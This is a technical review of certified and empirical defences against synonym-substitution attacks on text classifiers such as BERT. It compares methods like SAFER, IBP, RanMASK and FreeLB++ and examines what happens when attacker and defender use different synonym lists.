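At best, a defence built on a list of synonyms guarantees that the model's prediction stays the same as long as every replacement word is on the defender's list. A single replacement from outside the list voids the guarantee, although the prediction may not change. Several well-known defences that use synonym lists only make the model harder to fool in tests, without guaranteeing anything.

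Adversarial training trains a model on some of the harmful swaps, but there are too many combinations to try them all. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed at most eight replacements per word, and the median IMDB review still had 10^31 possible versions. A fixed list of synonyms lets the defender account for all the combinations at once, without testing each one.

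### The guarantee in symbols

Let a text x consist of the words x₁, …, x_L, and let S(xᵢ) be the words that the defender allows in place of xᵢ, including xᵢ itself. The altered texts that the defender has planned for are

B(x) = {x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S(xᵢ) for every i}

A certificate for x is a proof that the classifier f gives the correct label y to all of them:

f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ in B(x)

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that have such a certificate. It is a lower limit on the classifier's accuracy against any attack that stays within the synonym sets. Accuracy measured under a particular attack of this kind is an upper limit on accuracy against the best possible one, because the search can miss substitutions that would cause an error.

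### Giving synonyms the same code

The simplest defence gives a word and its synonyms the same vector. The classifier then receives identical input before and after a swap, so its prediction can't change.

Chains of near-synonyms can connect words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues linked every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, then merged all words connected by a chain. One group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words had no neighbours. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) reports that a classifier with merged synonyms scored 71.3% on IMDB both with and without an attack, but an ordinary LSTM gets 88.5% of unaltered reviews right.

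The Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), from Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, makes smaller groups. It goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the rarest:

1. If the word already has a code, skip it.
2. Otherwise, find up to 10 neighbours within a distance of 0.5 among counter-fitted GloVe vectors. If any of them have codes, copy the code of the closest one. If none do, the word becomes its own code.
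3. Give this code to all the word's neighbours that don't have one yet.

The defender then replaces every word with its code and trains the classifier in the usual way.

Suppose "nice" is a neighbour of "pleasant", "pleasant" of "enjoyable", and "enjoyable" of "fun", and that "nice" and "fun" are the most frequent of the four. SEM uses "nice" as the code for both "nice" and "pleasant", and "fun" as the code for both "fun" and "enjoyable". This makes two groups, whereas full merging would have put all four words in one.

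The Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) guarantees a constant prediction only for swaps between words that share a code, and not all synonyms on its list do. Swapping "pleasant" for "nice" has no effect on the classifier because the two share a code, but swapping "pleasant" for "enjoyable" changes its input, even though they are also listed as synonyms.

### Training on the space between synonyms

Another approach keeps the words' vectors separate and trains the classifier on the whole region between them. This region, the convex hull, contains every weighted average

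v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_T v_T

where v₁ to v_T are the vectors of a word and its synonyms, no weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. For three words in a plane, it is the triangle with the words at its corners. Because the region is continuous, the defender can use gradients to look for places where the classifier does badly.

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) draw the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. Their method, DNE, then moves each point in a direction that increases the classifier's error, and trains on the points along the way. At test time it classifies several random versions of the text and averages the results, giving more weight to confident predictions.

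DNE also trains on synonyms of synonyms. If an attacker has already changed "nice" to "pleasant", the random versions at test time will come from the region around "pleasant", which includes "enjoyable". Zhou and colleagues give these indirect synonyms less than half the weight of direct ones, because including them slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary texts.

ASCC, the method of Dong and colleagues, searches for the most harmful weights instead of drawing them at random. It penalises weights spread over many words, since an attacker can't use a point halfway between two words. This penalty raised a CNN's accuracy on IMDB under a greedy attack from 61.6% to 75.7%. An LSTM trained with ASCC kept 79.0% accuracy under the genetic attack and 77.1% under the greedy one, while an undefended LSTM kept 1% or less. On unaltered reviews, ASCC lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 88.5% to 82.5%. BERT's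 accuracy on unaltered reviews fell further, from 92.2% to 77.5%, while its accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%.

Neither DNE nor ASCC provides a certificate, because random draws and gradient searches can both miss a harmful combination of substitutions. Dong and colleagues tested ASCC against a greedy attack they call PWWS, but they ran PWWS's search with the counter-fitted synonyms that ASCC had trained on, so the result doesn't measure protection against WordNet synonyms.

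### Pushing a box through the network

Jia and colleagues do obtain certificates, using interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces a word's set of vectors with a box that contains them all, running in each dimension from the lowest coordinate of any permitted word to the highest.

Take a one-word review, "good", for which the list allows "great" and "fine". These are made-up vectors with two dimensions:

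- good = (2, 1)
- great = (3, 2)
- fine = (1, 0)

The box runs from 1 to 3 in the first dimension and from 0 to 2 in the second. Suppose the classifier computes the score v₁ − 0.25v₂ and labels the review positive if the score is above zero. The lowest score in the box combines the smallest v₁ with the largest v₂, and the highest does the reverse:

lowest = 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5

highest = 3 − 0.25 × 0 = 3

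The whole interval is above zero, so the review stays positive whichever of the three words it contains.

A real network has many units per layer. Each produces an interval like this one, and together the intervals form the box for the next layer. If a unit has weights a and bias b, and its input box has centre m and half-widths r, its output lies between

a · m + b − |a| · r and a · m + b + |a| · r

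In the example, m = (2, 1) and r = (1, 1), which gives 1.75 ± 1.25, the same interval as before. At the last layer, the defender checks whether the correct label has the highest score even in the worst case.

The box also contains points that don't correspond to any word. If the score were v₁ − v₂, "good", "great" and "fine" would all score 1, so no permitted swap could change the score. But the corner (1, 2) of the box scores −1, so the certificate fails. The convex hull would avoid this because it is the line segment from "fine" to "great", where every point scores 1. But boxes are much easier to propagate through a deep network.

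Jia and colleagues reduce the problem by training the network to have narrow intervals. They add the worst-case loss over the box to the ordinary training loss and put a trainable layer in front that rearranges the word vectors so that synonyms fit into tighter boxes. When they didn't use the layer in this way, they couldn't certify more than 52.2% of reviews in their development set.

Their best model, a CNN, had a certified accuracy of 74.2% on IMDB and got 75.0% right under the genetic attack. Its worst-case accuracy within the sets must therefore lie between these figures on the 1,000 reviews tested. For a normally trained CNN, the limits were 0.1% and 7.9%, which shows how little IBP can prove about a model that wasn't trained for it. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over 3 hours.

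*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same technique, interval bound propagation (IBP), to swaps of single characters as well as synonyms. IBP has not worked for large models, because the excess width of the intervals grows from layer to layer. When *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried it on BERT, the intervals were too wide to be useful.

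### Averaging over random swaps

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies a classifier using only its outputs. It makes many random versions of a text by swapping words, classifies each version, and outputs the most common label. A related defence hides random words instead of swapping them.

SAFER gives each word x two sets. The synonym set Sₓ contains the substitutes the certificate covers, which are words whose counter-fitted GloVe vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to that of x. The perturbation set Pₓ contains the words that the defence itself swaps in at random. These are the 100 words most similar to x among all those connected to it by a chain of synonyms, or all the connected words if there are fewer than 100.

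The defence has a certificate for a text X with correct label y if

Δ = g(X, y) − g(X, y_B) − 2q_X > 0

The quantities are:

- g(X, y): the share of random versions that get the correct label.
- g(X, y_B): the share that get the most common wrong label, y_B.
- q_X: the most by which any permitted attack can change either share.

An attack changes the shares because the random versions now come from the perturbation sets of the replacement words. If these sets largely overlap with the original ones, most of the random versions could have come from either text. For each word, SAFER finds the permitted synonym whose perturbation set overlaps least with the word's own, and calls the overlapping share qₓ. If the attacker may change R words, the calculation uses the R words with the smallest overlaps:

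q_X = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R

The certificate subtracts q_X twice because, at worst, the correct label loses q_X and the wrong label gains q_X. Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word.

Suppose 80% of the random versions of a text get the correct label and 20% the wrong one. With two changeable words whose overlaps are 0.95, q_X is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so Δ = 0.6 − 0.195 = 0.405 and the text has a certificate. With ten such words, q_X is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40 and Δ is about −0.2, so the proof fails, although the model might still withstand every permitted attack on this text.

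Long reviews can still be certified because many words do not reduce the margin. A word connected to fewer than 100 others shares one perturbation set with all of them, so the overlap is 1.

SAFER estimates the shares from a sample of random versions, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, for instance 1%. With BERT, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. With a CNN, they certified 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for the method of Jia and colleagues. Jia and colleagues themselves reported 74.2% for that method, probably in part because the two papers built their synonym sets differently, and certified accuracies are only comparable if they refer to the same list.

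SAFER draws from the perturbation set uniformly, so a distant word is as likely as a close one. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) ranks a word's synonyms by similarity and makes the closer ones more likely. If "excellent" is the closest synonym of "good" and "admirable" the fourth closest, "admirable" is e^(−3ε) times as likely as "excellent", where ε controls how quickly the probabilities fall. With ε = 0.1, that ratio is 0.74. The random versions therefore stay closer to the original meaning, which should help the classifier label them correctly.

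The certificate then takes the form of a budget. Replacing a word with its closest synonym costs 1, with its fourth closest 4, and so on. The prediction can't change as long as the total cost is no more than the larger of

(1/2ε) × log(p_A / p_B) and −(1/ε) × log(1 − p_A + p_B)

where p_A is the probability of the leading label across the random versions and p_B that of the runner-up. If p_A is 0.9, p_B is 0.1 and ε is 0.1, the two values are 11.0 and 16.1. The certificate covers sixteen swaps to the closest synonym, or four to the fourth closest.

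Text-CRS has another certificate, designed for inserted words, that needs no synonym list. It adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors and covers attacks that keep the total distance the vectors move within a limit. Zhang and colleagues note that it can also cover other kinds of edit. It would therefore cover a swap from any source if the new word's vector is close enough to the old one's. Text-CRS had an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across all the kinds of edit they tested, including reordered and deleted words.

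### One swap outside the list

In the example with the box, suppose an attacker tries two words that aren't on the defender's list, "nice", with the vector (0.8, 0), and "decent", with the vector (0.2, 1.2). The review stays positive with "nice", which scores 0.8, but the label changes with "decent", which scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The certificate covers neither word. It would cover an unlisted word whose vector lay inside the box, but in a real model the vector would have to be within the limits in every one of many dimensions.

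SAFER's formula leads to the same conclusion. An unlisted word's perturbation set may share nothing with the original word's, so the overlap can be 0. A single zero makes the product zero and raises q_X to 1. Δ is then at most 1 − 2 = −1, even if the classifier labelled every random version of the original text correctly.

Attacks on long texts often make many swaps, and the certificate needs all of them to be on the list. Assume, purely for illustration, that each swap has a 73% chance of being on it, independently of the others. The chance that all ten swaps in a text are covered is

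0.73¹⁰ ≈ 0.043

or about 4%. For five swaps it would be 21%. In the remaining cases, the classifier may still be right, but nothing guarantees it. Real swaps aren't independent, and an attacker who knows the list can deliberately choose a word that isn't on it.

The five defences below all take their lists from counter-fitted vectors:

| Defence | Words it covers | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| SEM | Words with the same code, from up to 10 neighbours within a distance of 0.5 | Yes |
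| DNE | 8 nearest neighbours, plus their neighbours in training | No |
| ASCC | 8 nearest neighbours | No |
| IBP (Jia and colleagues) | 8 nearest neighbours that also pass a language-model check | Yes |
| SAFER | Words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | Yes, with a small chance of error |

Even an attack that uses the same vectors can choose words outside these lists. TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours, so most of its candidates can lie outside a set of 8. The original genetic attack can also replace the same word more than once, ending with a word that is not on the original word's list. Jia and colleagues changed the attack to prevent this, because they needed a fixed set to certify.

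Ye and colleagues write that their BERT model's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least 87.35%, its certified accuracy. This follows only if TextFooler is restricted to SAFER's synonym sets. They leave attacks that use words outside these sets to future work, and suggest adding an "unknown word" symbol to every set as a crude first step.

Researchers compute certificates for the original test texts, but a deployed classifier may receive only the altered text. A certificate for the altered text protects the original prediction only if each original word is on its replacement's synonym list. SAFER assumes that the synonym relation works in both directions, but lists of nearest neighbours don't ensure this, because a word can be among another's eight nearest neighbours without the reverse being true.

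### The cost of a longer list

A defender could try to cover more attacks by adding words to the list, but with IBP each addition can enlarge the box and never shrink it. If the list in the example also included "decent", the first dimension would run from 0.2 to 3. The lowest possible score would then be 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the review would lose its certificate even against "great" and "fine".

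Training can restore some certificates by making the classifier less sensitive to its input, but this also makes it less accurate. Jia and colleagues' CNN classified 81% of unaltered reviews correctly after this training, compared with 89% after normal training. It scored only 86% on its own training data, and making the network deeper or wider didn't help.

SAFER has a similar trade-off. More distant synonyms need larger perturbation sets, or the overlaps become too small. Ye and colleagues varied the maximum size of these sets, K, for a CNN on IMDB while keeping the synonym sets the same:

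| K | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

At K = 1,000, the proof covers nearly every review that the classifier gets right, but the classifier gets far fewer reviews right. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports a similar loss in its own comparison, where making SAFER more robust lowered its ordinary accuracy from 96% to 82%. The paper attributes this loss to the chains of synonyms, which connect many unrelated words.

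A longer list is also more likely to contain substitutes that change the correct label, such as "bad" for "good". A certificate that covers such a swap proves that the classifier will keep its original prediction, which is wrong for the altered text.

### Limits on how fast the output can change

Two recent methods limit how strongly the classifier's output reacts when its input vectors move. In July 2025, Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, introduced the growth bound matrix, M. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the steepest slope of output i with respect to input coordinate j. If a swap moves coordinate j by δⱼ, output i changes by at most

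Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

For example, if the entries are 0.5 and 0.2 and the movements are 1 and 2, the output changes by at most 0.9. Training adds the sum of all the entries to the loss, which pushes the slopes down.

In June 2026, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, added a limit on curvature, which is how fast the slopes themselves change. If Tᵢⱼₖ limits the second derivatives, output i changes by at most

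Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

But M already bounds the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound on its own, and the extra term can only loosen it. Any benefit from the extra term must come from its effect on training, where it favours smoother models.

The 2025 paper reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, and the 2026 paper reports 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions on ten topics. Each figure is identical to the accuracy the same paper reports under the particle-swarm attack with HowNet. The figures measure how often that attack failed, not how many texts were proved robust.

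The 90.7% also leaves out every question that the model got wrong before the attack. The model's accuracy on unaltered questions was 63.3%, so it withstood the attack on roughly 57% of all questions. The earlier method's 67.3% is apparently a share of all the questions tested. If so, the reported gain of 23.4 points becomes a loss of about 10. With the same correction, the newer method scores lower than the earlier one in all twelve comparisons between them.

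Both papers state that they take each word's 8 nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in GloVe space. They cite Jia and colleagues and Dong and colleagues for this setting. Both of those groups used counter-fitted vectors, so it isn't clear whether the GloVe vectors were counter-fitted too.

The tests of both methods included other synonym sources, which the ASCC designers' own test did not. With the 2025 method, a CNN that classified 90.2% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly kept 76.3% accuracy under the WordNet attack, 76.6% under the counter-fitted attack and 84.3% under the HowNet attack. An undefended CNN kept less than 3% under each. The similar results for WordNet and counter-fitted vectors make sense, because the entries of M for a CNN depend only on the network's weights, so this part of the training doesn't favour any synonym list. A proof would still need a limit on how far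 the vectors can move, and a HowNet word can lie well beyond 0.5.

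## What happens when attacker and defender use different synonym lists?

Three defences that rely on synonym lists lost more than half of their protection against TextFooler when the attacker used a different list. Li and colleagues measured this in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, which tested ten existing defences and one of their own against the same three attacks. They object that earlier tests let the defender train with the attacker's list, although defenders cannot control which words an attacker will use.

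### One defence, two lists

All the classifiers were versions of BERT that classified AG News stories or IMDB reviews. TextFooler and TextBugger took their candidates from counter-fitted vectors, and BERT-Attack took its candidates from BERT. Three of the defences need a synonym list. SAFER classifies random versions of a text, while DNE and ASCC train on the space between a word and its synonyms. Li and colleagues built these lists from plain GloVe vectors. They ran PWWS only in the trials that set the attacks' limits, with candidates from word vectors instead of WordNet.

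They then gave the three defences the attacker's list and repeated the test on AG News. Undefended BERT classified 19.1% of the texts correctly under TextFooler and 23.5% under TextBugger. The table shows the accuracy under attack of the defended models, and how much of the gain over undefended BERT remained with the GloVe list:

| Defence | TextFooler: attacker's list | TextFooler: GloVe list | Gain kept | TextBugger: attacker's list | TextBugger: GloVe list | Gain kept |
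|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 46% | 55.4% | 41.2% | 55% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 37% | 42.2% | 28.2% | 25% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 46% | 44.2% | 37.0% | 65% |

SAFER, for example, gained 27.5 percentage points under TextFooler with the attacker's list and 12.7 with the GloVe list, which is 46% as much. Each accuracy comes from 1,000 texts and could be off by about 3 points, so the difference between 37% and 46% means little.

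The GloVe list may also be worse whatever the attacker uses, because plain GloVe neighbours include many antonyms, which counter-fitting pushes away. The antonyms don't seem to have done much harm here, though. All three defences classified unaltered stories slightly better with the GloVe list, by 0.5 to 0.9 points, perhaps because an antonym rarely changes the topic of a news story. A cleaner test would pair two good lists, such as WordNet for the defender and counter-fitted vectors for the attacker.

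Even when the defences used the attacker's list, all three defended models misclassified most of the texts under TextFooler. The lists probably still differed in length, since TextFooler could try 50 neighbours per word, while DNE and ASCC normally cover 8.

On IMDB, Li and colleagues found that SAFER with the GloVe list classified 39.5% of reviews correctly under TextFooler, compared with the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues had certified for swaps within SAFER's synonym sets. The two groups also combined the random versions of each review differently. Ye and colleagues took a majority vote, and Li and colleagues averaged the scores.

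### How far do the lists overlap?

Li and colleagues report that 69.7% of the words on the defender's list also appear in the attacker's vocabulary. For these words, the attacker's list includes 73% of the defender's synonyms. If every word has about the same number of synonyms, the attacker could use roughly half of the swaps the defender prepared for (0.697 × 0.73 = 0.51).

A guarantee depends on the reverse figure, the share of the attacker's synonyms that the defender's list includes. Swaps that only the defender lists may waste some training, but they can't break the guarantee. Swaps that only the attacker lists can. Li and colleagues don't report this share, and their 73% doesn't determine it. If the defender lists D synonyms for a word and the attacker lists A, the share is

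0.73 × D / A

When both lists have 50 synonyms, the defender's list covers 73% of the attacker's. When the defender's list has 8 and the attacker's still has 50, it covers 12%. If the attacker picks three swaps at random from their list, the chance that the defender's list covers all three is 39% in the first case and 0.2% in the second.

In *SemRoDe*, GloVe and counter-fitted candidates had an average overlap of only 10.4%, measured as shared words divided by all distinct words. By this measure, two lists of 50 words that shared 73% of them would overlap by 57%, while a list of 8 that shared 73% of its words with a list of 50 would overlap by 11%. The second case is probably closer to the truth.

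TextFooler picks the most damaging candidate for each word rather than a random one. Training on the defender's listed swaps should make those swaps less damaging, so the attack should choose unlisted words more often. But TextFooler's filters also reject some distant neighbours, which the defender is less likely to have listed, and this favours listed words. Researchers would have to count how many swaps in the successful attacks were on the defender's list to find out which effect is larger.

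### FreeLB++: larger changes in vector space

Some defences need no list at all. FreeLB, an older form of adversarial training, adds a change δ to the word vectors of a training text, chosen to increase the classifier's error, and trains on the result. It builds up δ in steps:

δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the error with respect to δ, ‖g‖ is its length, and α is the length of each step. If δ becomes longer than a limit ε, FreeLB shrinks it to length ε. The limit is usually very small, for example 0.01.

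In FreeLB++, Li and colleagues removed the limit on the length of δ and took more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. After t steps of size α, δ can be roughly t × α long, so the classifier trains on larger changes, whether or not they lead towards a synonym.

In a separate test on FreeLB, raising ε from 0.01 to 1 had the same effect as removing the limit. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.5% to 45.8%, but accuracy under BERT-Attack fell slightly, from 43.6% to 42.5%. The same change to PGD-K, a similar method, raised accuracy from 21.8% to 45.2% under TextFooler and from 31.5% to 45.3% under BERT-Attack.

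With FreeLB++, accuracy under attack rose with the number of steps, peaked at 30, and then fell. Li and colleagues suggest that the altered vectors eventually become too different from those of real texts.

### RanMASK: hiding words at random

RanMASK makes many copies of a text, hides a random share of the words in each, classifies the copies and combines the results. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, give the example of an attacker who changes "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". The defence makes five copies, each with two of the five words hidden. The classifier labels three copies positive, one negative and one neutral, so the majority vote is still positive.

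If a copy hides every word that the attacker changed, it is the same before and after the attack. RanMASK can therefore offer a certificate that depends on how many words change, but not on what replaces them. For a text of h words, of which d have changed and k stay visible, the chance that a copy hides all the changed words is

C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. Zeng and colleagues issue a certificate if this chance, multiplied by the share p of copies of the original text that get the correct label, exceeds 0.5. (In practice they use a slightly cautious estimate of p, because it comes from a sample.)

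When 90% of the words in a 43-word news story are hidden, four stay visible. If p is 0.9 and the attacker changes five words, the chance that a copy hides all five is 0.598. Multiplying this by p gives 0.54, so the story has a certificate. With six changed words, the product is 0.48 and the certificate fails.

The condition is slightly too loose for a strict proof because it assumes that copies showing a changed word were originally right about as often as other copies. An attacker will choose important words, and copies that show them are probably right more often than average, so the attack can remove more correct votes than the formula allows for. In the worst case, all the copies that show a changed word were right before the attack and are wrong after it. The correct label then keeps 0.9 − 0.402 = 0.498 of the copies after five changes, which is just too few. After four changes it keeps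 0.57, so a strict certificate would cover four words instead of five.

When Zeng and colleagues hid 90% of the text, they could certify, by their own condition, at least half of AG News stories against any change of five words. Accuracy on unaltered stories was 91.1%, compared with 96.2% when they hid 40%. On SST-2, they could certify at least half the sentences against two changes, but accuracy fell to between 81% and 83%, from 92.4% with light masking. The sentiment of a short review may depend on a single word, which heavy masking usually hides.

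*MaskPure* (2024) is a later defence that also masks words at random. At masking rates of 50%, 60% and 70%, its median certificate on AG News covered one or two words, the same number as RanMASK's at each rate.

These certificates allow any replacement, so they also cover swaps that change the correct label. But they don't cover every change the benchmark's attacks can make, since those attacks may replace up to 12 words in a 43-word story.

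### The attacker's source still matters

The two defences without a list also gave different results against different sources. These are the accuracies under attack that Li and colleagues report, with averaged scores for RanMASK:

| Defence | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
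| RanMASK | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 36.0% |

On AG News, FreeLB++ defends better than RanMASK against attacks that use counter-fitted synonyms, but RanMASK defends better against attacks that use substitutes proposed by BERT. A researcher who tested only one of these attacks could therefore choose the weaker defence against the other.

The raw accuracies exaggerate some of the differences, because BERT-Attack was the weaker attack on AG News even without a defence. RanMASK's gains over undefended BERT were similar against the two attacks, at 18.8 points for TextFooler and 22.3 for BERT-Attack. FreeLB++ gained 32.4 points against TextFooler and 14.6 against BERT-Attack. On IMDB the pattern reversed. FreeLB++ gained about 35 points against both attacks, while RanMASK gained 11.7 against TextFooler and 30.2 against BERT-Attack.

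RanMASK's results also depend on the settings of the attack. Zeng and colleagues tested it on AG News with the same masking rate, BERT and averaged scores as Li and colleagues. It did better against TextFooler (47.3%) than against BERT-Attack (38.3%), the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. Undefended BERT scored only 5.6% and 16.3% respectively, so the attacks were evidently stronger than in Li and colleagues' experiment. Neither experiment is enough to conclude that masking works best against one particular synonym source.

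On SNLI's short sentences, RanMASK gave almost no protection against substitutes proposed by BERT. An undefended RoBERTa model had 0.6% accuracy under BERT-Attack, and RanMASK with averaged scores raised this to only 1.2%.

Zeng and colleagues also tried hiding words to which a BERT-based language model gives a low probability in context, because an attacker is more likely to have put them there. On SST-2, this raised accuracy from 12.9% to 23.4% under TextFooler and from 11.4% to 22.8% under BERT-Attack. The gains were similar even though BERT-Attack chooses words to which BERT gives a high probability.

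### Why voting can look stronger than it is

SAFER and RanMASK can combine the results for their random copies by averaging the scores or by counting votes. When they vote, they look much more robust. Li and colleagues report these accuracies under TextFooler on AG News:

| Defence | Averaged scores | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% |
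| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% |

TextFooler uses the classifier's confidence to guide its search. Suppose a swap lowers the average score for "sports" across 100 copies of the text from 0.95 to 0.70. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the swap helps and builds on it. But if the attacker sees only the votes and "sports" is still the top label for every copy, the vote stays at 100 to 0, and the attacker may give up on a word that would have been useful in combination with others.

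The effect is strongest when the copies are almost identical, because they then nearly always vote alike. At a 5% masking rate, RanMASK hides only about two words of a typical news story, and Zeng and colleagues state that its certificate then covers close to zero words. Its 68.6% must therefore come mainly from misleading the attacker. With averaged scores, the 5% version is barely better than undefended BERT.

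Hiding the scores could still help in practice if attackers can only see the votes. But an attacker can use a label-only method, change several words at once, or prepare examples on another copy of the model whose scores are visible. Zeng and colleagues report that SAFER becomes much less robust when an attack changes more than one word at a time. Both groups recommend using averaged scores to compare defences.

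It is also unclear which synonym list produced SAFER's 78.6%. Li and colleagues print it beside the averaged-score result for the GloVe list, but Zeng and colleagues give the same figure and write that SAFER used TextFooler's synonyms.

### AdvFooler: noise inside the model

AdvFooler (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023, *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*) misleads the attacker without changing the text. It adds random noise to the input of every layer each time the classifier runs. The noise lowers accuracy on unaltered texts by at most 1%, but it distorts the scores that attacks use to rank words by importance. In one news story, the noise made "Yesterday" appear to be the most important word instead of "Airlines".

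AdvFooler needs no synonym list and no retraining. Hoang and colleagues used the attack limits of Li and colleagues and obtained these accuracies, without and with the noise:

| Model and dataset | TextFooler (counter-fitted vectors) | BERT-Attack (BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 36.8 → 50.1% | 46.5 → 53.4% |
| BERT, IMDB | 11.9 → 49.1% | 8.9 → 40.7% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 41.0 → 53.3% | 47.3 → 57.8% |
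| RoBERTa, IMDB | 11.4 → 63.7% | 8.2 → 49.4% |

The gain was larger against counter-fitted synonyms in all four cases, by 2 to 11 points. Undefended BERT scored 36.8% under TextFooler on AG News, but Li and colleagues measured 19.1% under supposedly the same limits, so only the gains are worth comparing between the two papers.

On IMDB, SAFER reached 50.5% under TextFooler with BERT and 63.6% with RoBERTa, almost the same as AdvFooler. If noise without synonyms can match SAFER, much of SAFER's protection on long reviews may come from its randomness rather than its synonym list. This would help explain why SAFER did fairly well on IMDB with the GloVe list. AdvFooler is also much faster. Classifying the IMDB test set took 75 seconds without a defence, 77 with AdvFooler and 1,772 with SAFER.

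Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who sends each query several times and averages the answers. Sending each query sixteen times would cut the noise to a quarter but require sixteen times as many queries. They also did not test an attacker who creates examples against a different model, which would avoid the noise during the search.

A label-only attack left undefended BERT with 58.3% accuracy and BERT with AdvFooler with 78.8% to 85.7%, depending on the amount of noise. This attack looks for altered texts that the classifier only just mislabels, so a little noise often restores the correct label. An attacker who kept only the examples that fooled the classifier several times in a row might do better.

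Noise can also be combined with adversarial training. On AG News, adding AdvFooler to a model trained with FreeLB raised its accuracy from 49.9% to 63.2% under TextFooler and from 52.0% to 63.2% under BERT-Attack.

### A test that includes WordNet

*Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022) presents Sample Shielding, another defence that doesn't use a synonym list. It classifies 100 random samples of a text, each with 30% of its words, and takes a vote. Unlike the benchmark of Li and colleagues, the test included PWWS with its usual WordNet synonyms.

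The attacker first worked on an undefended copy of the classifier, and the researchers then gave the altered texts to the defended one. BERT's accuracy on them was:

| Dataset | PWWS (WordNet) | TextFooler (counter-fitted vectors) | BERT-Attack (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 63.4% | 74.4% | 71.5% |
| Yelp | 71.1% | 69.9% | 75.1% |
| AG News | 70.5% | 75.5% | 72.0% |

No source was consistently the hardest to defend against. The largest gap, 11 points on IMDB, almost disappeared when the defence sampled whole sentences instead of words. Accuracy was then between 78.0% and 79.2% for all three attacks.

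In a second test, on 100 texts, the attacker knew about the defence and sent its queries through it. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on IMDB was 6%, compared with 14% to 19% when it attacked the undefended copy. Rusert and Srinivasan attribute the lower rate partly to the unreliable feedback from random samples. But an attacker who knows about the defence can still choose to attack the undefended copy, so the higher rates better measure what such an attacker could do.

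### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Bouri and Saoud criticise certified defences that assume access to the attacker's synonym set, but their own comparison may have the same problem. They tested several defences against PWWS, the genetic attack and particle swarm optimisation, which normally take their words from WordNet, counter-fitted vectors and HowNet respectively. The interval-based defence of Jia and colleagues had almost the same accuracy under all three attacks. A CNN with this defence scored 75.9%, 76.0% and 75.9% on IMDB, and 54.9%, 54.9% and 54.8% on Yahoo! Answers.

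This defence covers only a short list of vector neighbours, and WordNet and HowNet offer many other words. Such close agreement would be surprising if the attacks could use those words. The most likely explanation is that all three attacks chose from the same list, as the paper describes a single "perturbation setting" of eight GloVe neighbours. If so, the table mainly compares search methods, and the new method's good results under all three attacks are weak evidence that it protects against synonyms from different sources. The 2026 follow-up by Bouri and colleagues reprints the same figures for the older defences.

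The 2025 paper also reports that its method kept 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler with BERT on IMDB, twice the 45.3% it lists for FreeLB++. The FreeLB++ figure and most of the others in the comparison match those of Li and colleagues, who gave the list-based defences a different synonym list from the attacker's. Bouri and Saoud ran their own test on 500 reviews with TextFooler's original settings. Their table gives 9.5% for SAFER, where Li and colleagues report 39.5%, so the 3 was probably left out by mistake.

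*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) also applies random masking to search engine models that rank documents by relevance to a query. The attacker changes words in a low-ranked document to push it into the top ten results. Unlike CertDR, an earlier certified defence for such models, RobustMask works without a list of the attacker's synonyms. It reduced the success rate of PRADA, a word-substitution attack on ranking models, from 57.4% to 16.7%.

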